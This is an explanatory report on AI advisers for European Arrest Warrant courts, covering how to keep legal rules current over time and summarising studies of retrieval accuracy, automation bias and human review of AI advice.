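*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a case in which a police officer suspects a driver of being drunk and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. Before 24 August 2017, the order was unlawful. Since then, police have been able to order a sample themselves for certain traffic offences.

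Suppose the editors record the change three weeks late, on 15 September. They keep the original record but close it on that day. They then add one record for the old rule, now with an end date of 24 August, and one for the new rule.

| Date of police order | Date of question | Tool's answer | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March 2017 | 4 September 2017 | Unlawful | Yes |
| 3 September 2017 | 4 September 2017 | Unlawful | No |
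| 3 March 2017 | 20 September 2017 | Unlawful | Yes |
| 3 September 2017 | 20 September 2017 | Lawful | Yes |

If the editors had simply overwritten the old rule, the third answer would be wrong too.

The date that determines which version of the law applies can differ from one rule to the next. If Hungary made refusal optional from 1 March 2027, a judge ruling on 28 February would have to refuse, while one ruling the next day could choose whether to refuse. The date of the offence would make no difference unless the new law made it relevant.

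### Where retrieval loses the date, the country or the exception

Retrieval begins by splitting laws into short passages, which can separate a rule from its exceptions. If the software splits Article 4a, on absence from the trial, after its opening sentence, the tool may find the ground without its exceptions and raise a false flag. The country and the date of entry into force often appear only at the beginning or end of a law, so a passage from the middle lacks both. The developer should attach them to every passage. Prior and colleagues reduce the risk of losing exceptions by searching short passages but giving the model the complete section.

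Many systems search by converting the question and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selecting the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Two versions of a law will usually have very similar numbers if the only difference is that one uses "must" where the other uses "may". The Italian and Portuguese warrant laws will often have similar numbers too, because both implement the same Framework Decision. A more powerful search won't reliably separate them, so the tool should exclude laws from the wrong countries and dates before it searches.

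Some systems use another model to rank the results. In an experiment described by Prior and colleagues, Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages without changing the content. The models ranked the apparently newer passages higher. If the case concerns an offence from 2015, that preference can put a newer version of the law above the one that applies.

The language model that then writes the answer may apply the law badly even when it has the right text. In the Thai study, 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received the correct version of the exact provisions the court had relied on. None scored above 5.8 out of 10 on the grading scale for the Thai bar exam.

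A citation to "section 81a" doesn't identify which version of the section it refers to. When the Thai researchers gave the models the current text of a law that had changed, the quality of the answers fell, but the score for citing the right sections stayed almost the same. A citation should therefore include the version and the dates when it was in force. Ordinary code should copy these details from the index so that the model can't make them up.

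### What tests have measured

*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, tested commercial legal research tools. Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products each gave false or wrongly sourced information in 17% to 33% of their answers. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. These results are for products from more than two years ago.

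Prior and colleagues tested how well language models handle changes in the law. They used a language model to write 697 questions about German statutes, and legal reviewers accepted 312 of them. In some questions, the law had changed after the models' training data ended. In others, an older version applied because of when the events took place. The models answered from memory, with web search, or with retrieval limited to versions in force on the date in the question. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

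The table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome. It leaves out questions about old law that required several provisions. It shows only one of the two retrieval methods; the other performed similarly.

| Model | Law that applies | Memory | Web search | Retrieval with date filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than training data | 24% | 63% | 87% |
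| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than training data | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Date-filtered retrieval did best for every model, and removing the filter in a smaller test substantially lowered accuracy. Web search was much less reliable. On questions about old law, it did better when the events were recent, probably because search engines favour current text.

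The scores from memory may be somewhat too low, because the prompt told models to use only the legal texts provided and to decline if they had too little information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions about new law. ChatGPT-5.1 answered all of them, but never with fully correct reasoning. Its 40% score is also less impressive than it looks, because many questions had only two possible outcomes.

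Even with date-filtered retrieval, only about half the answers on new law had fully correct reasoning. A judge who checks only the conclusion would miss many of the flaws in reasoning. The test also made filtering easy, because software could read the relevant date from the question. A warrant may contain the dates of the offence, the trial, the judgment and the warrant itself, so a simple filter could easily choose the wrong one.

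The Thai study found much smaller effects. Using the current text instead of the text in force at the time of the decision lowered scores by 0.25 points out of 10 when the law had been amended, and by 0.79 when it no longer existed. Test design explains much of the difference between the studies. Prior and colleagues kept only questions where the change affected the answer, but 331 of the 759 Thai cases on amended law involved changes in wording alone. Those changes had no effect on scores, while scores fell by an average of 0.45 points in the 428 cases where the rule had changed.

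Historical retrieval recovered only part of the loss, 0.11 points for amended law and 0.47 for repealed law. One reason is that the search found the right provisions only 40% of the time in the current index and 48% in the historical one. The Thai study also generally used the law in force on the date of the decision, although some courts had applied laws no longer in force by then.

More recent models still fall short. In November 2026 the Thai team gave 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, access to the law in force and ranked them on 500 cases. The best scored 7.78 out of 10.

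A court can't assume that a tool with a high score on a standard legal test uses the right version of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 such tests and found none that graded this. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) makes the same criticism of LegalBench-RAG, a widely used retrieval test.

### Matching legal concepts across languages

When EU law changes, someone has to find the matching provisions in every national law, and those laws use different terms. In *Towards semi-automating European legislative harmonisation analysis*, Audrito, Spada and colleagues (2025) listed 198 concepts from the Framework Decision and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to find their counterparts in French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish law.

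An expert checked 200 results. The model identified the right passage in 99.5% of them but correctly judged whether the match was full, partial or absent in only 75.5%. Most mistakes were false alarms. The model reported 67 partial matches, and the expert agreed with only 22. Of the 104 full matches it reported, 101 were correct.

The false alarms would waste a maintenance team's time, but the three wrong full matches are more worrying because they could hide a real difference. For example, the Framework Decision allows states to let people revoke their consent to surrender, while Portuguese law forbids this, even though the two provisions share most of their vocabulary.

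The researchers used English translations throughout, so the study shows little about matching laws in their original languages. The expert who checked the results had also written the list of concepts. A team could use a model to suggest matches, then have a lawyer who reads the national language confirm each one. The tool should store each confirmed match so that nobody has to search for it again when the law changes.

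### What to do when the law changes

The first task is to watch the official sources: the EU's Official Journal, national gazettes, judgments of the Court of Justice and national supreme courts, and the Commission's infringement decisions. The UK publishes statutes as they stood on past dates, but Germany has no official machine-readable archive of old versions, so Prior and colleagues had to use a private website. AI could help spot and compare changes, but *Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring the Application of EU Law* (Sartor and Dal Pont, 2025) reports only limited results from experimental projects so far and recommends human review of any automated assessment.

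An editor then identifies every rule the change affects, which is why each record lists the provisions it depends on. If Italy lowered its age of criminal responsibility, the change would probably appear in the criminal code, and a team that watched only the warrant law would miss it. Small edits can matter too. A Thai bankruptcy law once protected certain buyers from "the two preceding sections". An amendment replaced those words with "Section 115", which removed the protection against section 114.

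If a change in the law is already in force, the editor should suspend the affected rules at once. The tool then returns "cannot determine: law under review" for those grounds and continues to check the others. When a parliament announces a change in advance, the team can prepare and test the new version early and give it a future start date.

Before the rule goes back into use, the team reruns all the old tests and adds cases from the day before and the day after the change. Answers for earlier dates should stay the same. If the tool includes a language model, the team should also ask it directly about the change, since it may answer from its training data instead of the new text.

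Finally, the team looks for past cases that the tool got wrong. For an amendment, these are cases where d is on or after the day the new rule took effect and q is before the day the editors recorded it. In the blood-sample example, the search would cover police orders from 24 August onwards that users asked about before 15 September. The search works only if the court has stored the rule version with each case.

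When the Court of Justice interprets a provision, it normally explains what the provision has meant since it took effect. The tool's earlier answers may therefore have been wrong even if the editors updated it promptly, so the team should check every past case that used the rule.

Software can rerun these cases and pass on only those where the answer changes. A lawyer should first review the cases of people still in custody awaiting surrender, because the executing court may be able to correct the mistake before they leave. If someone has already been surrendered, the court should tell them and their lawyer, who may still be able to use the information in the issuing state. National law determines whether a court can formally reopen the case. The team should also review wrongful refusals, since the issuing state may be able to send a new warrant.

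### Who should maintain 27 legal systems

No one has published figures on how much work it takes to maintain a warrant tool, but Audrito and colleagues took about 32 hours to identify and link the concepts in the Framework Decision. At that rate, similar work on 27 national laws would take about 864 hours, roughly half a working year, before anyone wrote or tested a rule.

The time needed to maintain the tool depends on how often the law changes. Suppose each of the 27 states has two relevant changes a year, and each change takes three days to encode, test and approve. That makes 162 days a year. If five EU rulings a year each require half a day of checking per state, they add about 68 days. The total is about 230 working days, or roughly one full-time post. Spread over the 7,330 surrender proceedings that states reported for 2023, that is about 15 minutes per case.

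This seems reasonable, given the harm that missing a ground can cause. But no single lawyer knows 27 legal systems, so the work would need a part-time expert in each state and a central editor. Reviewing case law could also take far longer than these assumptions allow, since it took FACILEX's experts a lot of work for only nine countries.

Project grants are a poor way to pay for updates because they are temporary. FACILEX's funding period has ended, and EuroLegalBot's runs until the end of 2026. Universities can build such tools but rarely have money for permanent legal editors. Commercial publishers already employ editors, but defence lawyers might have to pay for access to their tools. Justice ministries know about new legislation first, but they shouldn't control the rules alone because a ministry has an interest in presenting its own law as compliant, as the Hungarian dispute shows.

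The work is probably best shared. Ministries would report each change in the law and its dates before it takes effect, and independent lawyers in each state would encode and approve it. A permanent EU body would fund the work, run the common tests and have the power to suspend a rule. The European Judicial Network, which connects judges and prosecutors across the EU, already publishes information on national warrant laws and could take on this role if it had a stable budget.

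Courts might give an officially maintained tool too much authority by treating its code as the law itself. Sartor and Dal Pont argue that laws should remain in ordinary language so that people can challenge the interpretation programmers chose. The tool should therefore always link to the legal text and name the lawyer or institution that approved the rule.

Each rule should also have an expiry date. If no lawyer has confirmed the rule by then, the tool should stop answering on that ground and show when someone last checked the rule. If the funding ran out, the tool would shut down one ground at a time instead of continuing to give courts answers based on old law.

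## How decision-makers respond to AI advice

Even a tool with current, well-tested rules will sometimes be wrong, and the harm depends on what the judge does with its answer. The judge may act on wrong advice, for example by refusing surrender because the tool wrongly flagged a problem. The judge may also overlook something the tool did not flag, such as an earlier judgment in another state.

Automation bias includes both accepting a tool's false flag and overlooking a legal ground the tool missed. The omission is harder to catch because the judge can check a false flag against the file, but will find a missed ground only by looking for it independently. Yet most experiments on AI advice test how people respond to the recommendations they receive, and few test whether people notice what a tool has left out.

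### What an agreement rate can hide

People over-rely on a tool when they follow its incorrect advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. They rely on it selectively when they follow advice that suits their own views. For example, a judge might accept a tool's finding on Article 4(6) for citizens but question the same finding for foreign residents.

Many studies report how often people agreed with the tool, which isn't enough to tell these patterns apart. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice that is right in 80% of cases, and three judges each agree with it 70% of the time.

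| Judge | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Agrees with the tool | Decides correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 30% | 70% | 78% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| C | 62.5% | 100% | 70% | 50% |

Judge A catches most of the tool's errors, while judge C accepts all of them and rejects much of the tool's good advice. Even judge A does slightly worse than the tool would on its own. To tell these judges apart, researchers need to know which advice was wrong. They also need to know what the judges would have decided without the tool, because a judge who never looks at the advice will still agree with much of it.

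### Near-complete adoption in a hiring experiment

Some of the strongest evidence of deference comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online in the United States and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control their bias.

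Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no recommendations or neutral ones, but when the recommendations were biased, participants followed the bias closely. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates.

| Bias in the recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
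| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes the lead author, Kyra Wilson: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Participants resisted a little when the AI recommended only one racial group, but even then they followed its recommendations in 85% to 91% of decisions. Even people who called the recommendations poor were influenced by some of them.

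However, these participants lost nothing by following the AI. The four serious candidates were equally good, so someone short of time could reasonably let the recommendation break the tie. No single choice was a mistake, and the discrimination is visible only across many choices. By contrast, a judge who accepts a false finding about a time limit makes a mistake in that case, and the file may contain the evidence against the finding. The experiment shows how far people follow advice when they have no particular reason to reject it, but not whether they would follow advice that the documents in front of them contradict.

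### Weak influence on HR and banking professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a much weaker response among professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources (HR) or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicant had done well.

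One group decided without a model's grades. The second saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when a model's overall grade for one applicant was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, rather than automation bias.

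The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that overseers were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the system was fair, and concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Both statements fit the data, but a reader could easily misread them to mean that professionals do what AI recommends.

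Weak influence still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. A warrant tool that always underestimates foreign residents' ties to the executing state could have a similar effect. Even if each judge decided mostly independently, the same small influence in every case would add up to unequal treatment.

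The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory advice. In the researchers' tests, the generic model was about 91% accurate and the fair one about 85%, although both figures may be too high because the team had no separate test data. In follow-up interviews and workshops, the 13 participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Judges have the same problem, since they rarely find out about a legal ground that everybody missed.

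### Whether people follow only the advice they like

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals relied on the AI selectively, overriding the fair model to choose applicants who matched their own preferences and following the generic model more often when it shared those preferences. Their results don't clearly support this, because personal preferences had the same influence on choices whether people used the fair model, the generic model or no model.

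Agreement with the tool can be misleading here. Suppose one recruiter picks the man in 60% of mixed pairs and another in 40%, and neither looks at the tool. If the tool always recommends the man, the first recruiter will agree with it more often, although it has influenced neither of them. Selective reliance would mean that advice changes people's decisions more when they like it. The experiment gives good evidence that people keep their own biases when they use a tool, but little evidence that they rely on its advice selectively.

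Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to help courts identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. A 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from the recommendation based on it. Age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than recommended, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the recommendation implied.

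This may be selective reliance, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest bias against an out-group as one explanation. But the judges knew things about each defendant that the score left out, and some of those facts may have justified a different sentence. In warrant cases, researchers could separate the two explanations more easily by studying findings on fixed legal conditions, such as whether a time limit has expired. If judges accepted correct findings of expiry for people of some nationalities but rejected them for others, extra knowledge about the person would not explain the difference.

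### Explaining the tool's bias to its users

The warning in the Joint Research Centre experiment did not make people less willing to follow the discriminatory model. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed warning in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 lay people in the United States to make parole decisions without help, with a one-line AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The unaided decisions came first, last or in between. The chart showed how biased the AI was, against which ethnic group, and which facts about the prisoner contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts.

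Half of the AI's recommendations were right by design, so a participant who ignored them would agree with about half. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the explanatory chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI therefore influenced participants modestly, and the chart barely changed its influence.

Daish and colleagues mainly claim that the charts made decisions fairer. They measured fairness partly by the difference between each participant's accuracy for one group of prisoners and for another. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Fewer decisions tend to produce larger differences by chance, just as four coin tosses are more likely than forty to come out mostly heads.

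The table compares the average accuracy gaps with those expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap between men and women | Gap between Black and White prisoners | Gap expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 8 | 24.5 points | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| AI | 16 | 17.2 points | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
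| AI and chart | 32 | 11.0 points | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

Every observed gap is slightly smaller than chance alone would produce, so the apparent improvement could come entirely from the unequal numbers of decisions. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that these unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they do.

The study also has limited relevance to legal advice. Its participants weren't lawyers, and the AI gave no reasons that they could find persuasive or check. A judge who learns that a chatbot often misreads residence rules could check the residence documents, but the parole participants had no comparable way to tell whether a particular recommendation was wrong.

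### Bail judges and their overrides

Researchers have studied real judges most closely in bail decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a randomised trial compared decisions with and without the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that across 1,891 cases, judges who received the score's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Their errors did not change significantly, either for men and women or across racial groups.

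The judges would have made many of the same decisions without the score, so the 70% figure doesn't establish over-reliance. The other 30% weren't necessarily mistakes either. In a later analysis of bail decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score's recommendations alone had a higher error rate than unaided judges and called for cash bail too often. A judge who followed every recommendation might well have done worse. The unchanged error rate could mean that the judges ignored the score, that it mostly confirmed their own judgment, or that its good and bad effects cancelled out.

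*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025), which uses the Dane County trial as its main example, argues that a judge's response to advice depends partly on how researchers design the trial. For example, a judge who sees a score in only some cases may come to rely on it less than one who sees it every day. A trial could then underestimate the over-reliance that would develop after a full rollout.

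In Virginia, though, Stevenson and Doleac found that the sentencing score lost influence over time, apparently as judges became more familiar with it. Their simulation suggests that following the recommendations consistently would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending.

Overrides also vary in quality. Angelova and colleagues (2025), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, studied 62 bail judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this was a weak predictor of risk. The share of advice that judges override is therefore a poor measure of how well they review it.

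None of this transfers easily to a legal finding. A bail score predicts the future, so nobody can check it on the day of the decision, and judges may trust their own sense of a defendant at least as much as the score. A finding under Article 4(4) concerns a date and a rule, so its errors are in principle easier to catch, but only if the judge checks the finding.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

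The largest test with judges and a language model took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups:

- 1,197 received JudgeGPT, a chatbot for judges, and a course on how to use it.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 received only the general course.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are much weaker than today's best models. It searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes, and judges can open footnotes citing the passages it finds. Training greatly increased judges' use of it. Those who took the JudgeGPT course sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had the chatbot but took only the general course.

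Official records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts with different shares of judges who had received the chatbot and its course in early 2024. A district with the median share, about 20% of judges, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3% over the average.

The effect is surprisingly large. If all the extra cases came from that fifth of the judges, each of them resolved almost a third more cases. Yet judges who took the course logged in fewer than 60 times on average in the first 40 weeks. One session may cover a lot of work, and the judges did not report longer hours. The estimate uses only one year of records after the rollout, and another year would show whether the effect holds.

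The chat logs contain more direct evidence about reliance. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the point and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, judges delegated substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input from the judge. The course shifted use towards editing and summarising and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

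A judge who asks a chatbot what to decide may still check the answer carefully, and the logs don't show whether that happened. The researchers measured how judges used the tool and how much work they completed, but not how often they accepted a wrong answer. The trial therefore can't provide a rate of over-reliance, although it is the closest of these studies to the situation of a judge reading fluent legal advice.

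### Why appeals say little about correctness

Mehmood and colleagues examined quality in two main ways. First, they had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the rollout. The model's choices leaned towards the later opinions. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about which opinion was better 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). But an opinion can have clear writing and orderly reasoning and still apply a repealed law.

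A rise of 20 percentage points in the share of trained judges was also associated with a fall of about 0.15 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which is less than 1% of the average rate. The researchers treat this decline as only suggestive, because it is not statistically significant under their strictest corrections. The records cover only appeals heard at trial-court level by another judge in the same court system. High Court decisions may take several years to appear.

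Even complete appeal records would be a poor measure of correctness. An error leads to an appeal only if someone notices it, believes that an appeal could succeed, and has the money and time to bring one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 judgments are wrong, and the losing side appeals 20% of the wrong judgments and 2% of the right ones. That produces 10 + 19 = 29 appeals. Suppose a tool then doubles the number of wrong judgments to 100, but its fluent reasons persuade more people that they lost fairly, so the losing side appeals only 10% of the wrong judgments and still 2% of the right ones. Appeals would fall to 10 + 18 = 28 even though errors had doubled.

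The problem is worse for warrants, because nobody appeals on a ground that the tool, the judge and the defence lawyer all missed. A court that used appeals to check its tool would mostly learn about errors a lawyer had already found.

### The dispute over whether judges over-rely

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance on risk scores. Besides the frequent overrides and the results from Dane County and Virginia, they cite laboratory studies. In one, participants who saw the algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. The reviewers think this should calm the fear, common among lawyers, that such tools cause automation bias.

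This is a reasonable reading for American risk scores, but the review excludes tools that retrieve law or draft legal documents, so it can't settle the question for a warrant adviser. Frequent overrides also don't rule out over-reliance when the score is wrong, as judge C in the earlier example shows. The reviewers call for more long-term studies and note that good research covers only a few tools, almost all in the United States.

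Resisting AI advice can also lead to errors. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used language models to repeat a legal experiment that other researchers had run with professional judges. The model reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the judges. If a tool is that much better on a particular question, a judge who ignores it will make many avoidable errors. The comparison comes from a constructed case, though, and the judges did not see the model's answer, so it doesn't show whether judges would follow such advice.

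Several differences between the studies might explain why some found deference and others resistance.

#### Scores and reasoned text

It seems plausible that a language model's reasons and citations persuade judges more than a bare score does, but none of these studies gave judges the same advice in both forms. Fluent text can't be the only reason people defer, because participants in the hiring experiment deferred almost completely to bare recommendations.

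Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal writing tasks with or without GPT-4. The model made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Average grades can't show how often the students copied the model's mistakes or corrected them.

#### Experts and lay people

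Professional judges and recruiters resisted advice, while people recruited online followed it. Expertise might protect against over-reliance, but it doesn't explain why lay participants in the parole study moved only a little towards the AI.

Experts can also correct an AI's errors too little. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks remained 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. There was no clear difference when the score was too lenient. An overly harsh score hurts the student, much as a wrong report that no ground for refusal applies would hurt the requested person, but it is unknown whether judges would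 react like these graders.

#### Visible and hidden errors

Some errors are easy to confirm once someone looks. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, mentions a database of 1,598 cases in which lawyers or people representing themselves submitted AI-drafted documents with invented sources. The database includes only errors that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed.

Errors based on outdated law are harder to spot. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases about Indian contract law, including an amendment that changed when a court must order someone to perform a contract. Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers with high confidence ratings, Perplexity gave 9, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave 4. Meta AI often applied the old rule while rating its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. A judge who used that rating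 to decide which answers to check would often leave wrong answers unchecked.

Hidden errors are a plausible explanation for the hiring result, because participants could not see the bias in any single recommendation. They explain less about the Joint Research Centre experiment, where the screen showed how gender affected each grade. The professionals there followed the fair model as rarely as the biased one, so seeing the bias can't be what held them back.

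A better explanation may be whether people already had a view of their own. The HR and banking professionals had to state their preferences before they saw any applicants, and bail judges have years of experience with defendants. The hiring participants had little basis for choosing among four equally good candidates. If this is right, a judge will probably resist a tool that misstates familiar domestic procedure but defer to one that misstates the law of another country. Such deference would be a serious weakness in warrant cases, since double jeopardy, absence from the trial and prison conditions all depend on what happened abroad. No experiment described here tested this directly.

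#### Workload

The hiring participants had four minutes to review five CVs, which may have encouraged them to take the recommended answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite earlier research in which workload affected how people responded to automated advice. But all the hiring participants had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of their deference came from it.

The Pakistani judges decided an average of 115 cases a month and had another 143 pending. That workload gives a judge a reason to leave part of the reasoning to an AI tool, and a 10-day deadline for a final decision on a warrant may do the same. Average case numbers can hide the risk, because judges could over-rely on the tool mainly on their busiest days.

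#### Accountability

Judges have to give reasons, which a higher court may read. Online participants don't, which could partly explain why they deferred more. Yet accountability has not stopped lawyers from submitting invented cases. In the survey by John and colleagues, 81.6% of respondents knew that submitting such cases could be punished as contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Fear of a penalty may lead people to check whether a case exists, which is quick, but not whether it is still good law.

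The public probably won't put much pressure on courts to review AI advice properly. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, this difference disappeared overall, even if the human hardly examined the case. A court could therefore keep the public's confidence even if its judges approved whatever the tool recommended.

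## Designing the human review

If a nominal reviewer is enough to satisfy the public, the court itself has to make sure that the review is real. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar, oversight depends on whether the reviewer can detect errors and intervene effectively. A judge can always decline to follow an AI warrant adviser, so detecting its errors is harder than intervening. Detection depends first on what the screen shows the judge.

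### How the Default Assistant presents evidence

One of the most useful designs comes from debt collection in the United States. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment for the creditor without a trial, and the creditor may then take part of the person's wages. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. Superior Court staff there receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

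*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Default Assistant, which a Stanford team designed with the court's judges and attorneys. The tool covers seven requirements for claims by companies that buy old debts, and splits each requirement into smaller questions. For the time limit, it checks separately whether the complaint gives a date of last payment, whether the evidence supports that date, and whether the company sued within four years of it. A requirement is not met if any part of it fails.

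For each question, the tool follows the same steps:

1. Software converts the scanned file into text and retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that best match the question.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts quotations and tables that bear on the answer.
3. Ordinary code looks for each extract in the file, replaces the model's version with the original wording, and discards anything it can't find.
4. The model receives only the confirmed extracts and answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites them.

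The reviewer can open each citation on the original page, with the passage highlighted, before recording an answer.

The third step removes invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. One page of a warrant file might accurately record that an official delivered a summons to the person's address, while the next page shows that the person had moved out. If the search doesn't retrieve that next page, the model can't quote it. Worledge and colleagues found that such failures were rare in the 20 cases they used for development.

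A warrant adviser should also show where it searched, because it has nothing to quote when it finds no earlier judgment. If it reports "No foreign judgment found in pages 1–14. Annex B is unreadable," the reviewer knows to read Annex B.

### What the audit and the experiment found

To measure the court's existing errors, trained law students checked 188 cases in which it had granted a default judgment. Three students reviewed each case, and the majority answer counted. They found that 4% of the judgments should have been barred, 10% should have been for less money, and 32% needed amended papers first. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, covered 100 cases, of which four should have been barred, four needed a reduction, and 37 needed amendment.

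The team then randomly assigned 66 other law students to review cases with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. Students with the tool were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for the others (a relative gain of 6.0%), and worked 25.9% faster. The earlier version reported a 5.6% gain in accuracy and the same gain in speed. The tool alone would have been right about 93% of the time, roughly one percentage point less than the students who used it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

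Average accuracy combines two kinds of error. The table separates them, using counts calculated from the published rates for 204 reviews in each group. It leaves out two requirements that every case met.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without tool | Found with tool | Wrongly rejected without tool | Wrongly rejected with tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
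| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 128 | 70 |

Most of the improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer sound claims. They found only eight more defects with the tool, and six of those were in one requirement, which mainly involves comparing the amounts in two documents. An overlooked defect is equivalent to a missed ground, so the study is less encouraging for warrants than its headline figure.

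Worledge and colleagues also examined the cases where the tool was wrong. Students who saw the wrong answer usually corrected it, but they did somewhat worse than students who reviewed the same requirement without the tool. The difference was only a few cases per requirement, though it appeared across several requirements. The tool therefore caused some errors that people working alone would have avoided, but it prevented more than it caused.

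When the team replaced defendants' names with names typical of different racial groups and genders, the tool's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The test didn't include human reviewers, so it can't rule out that they trust the tool more for some defendants than for others.

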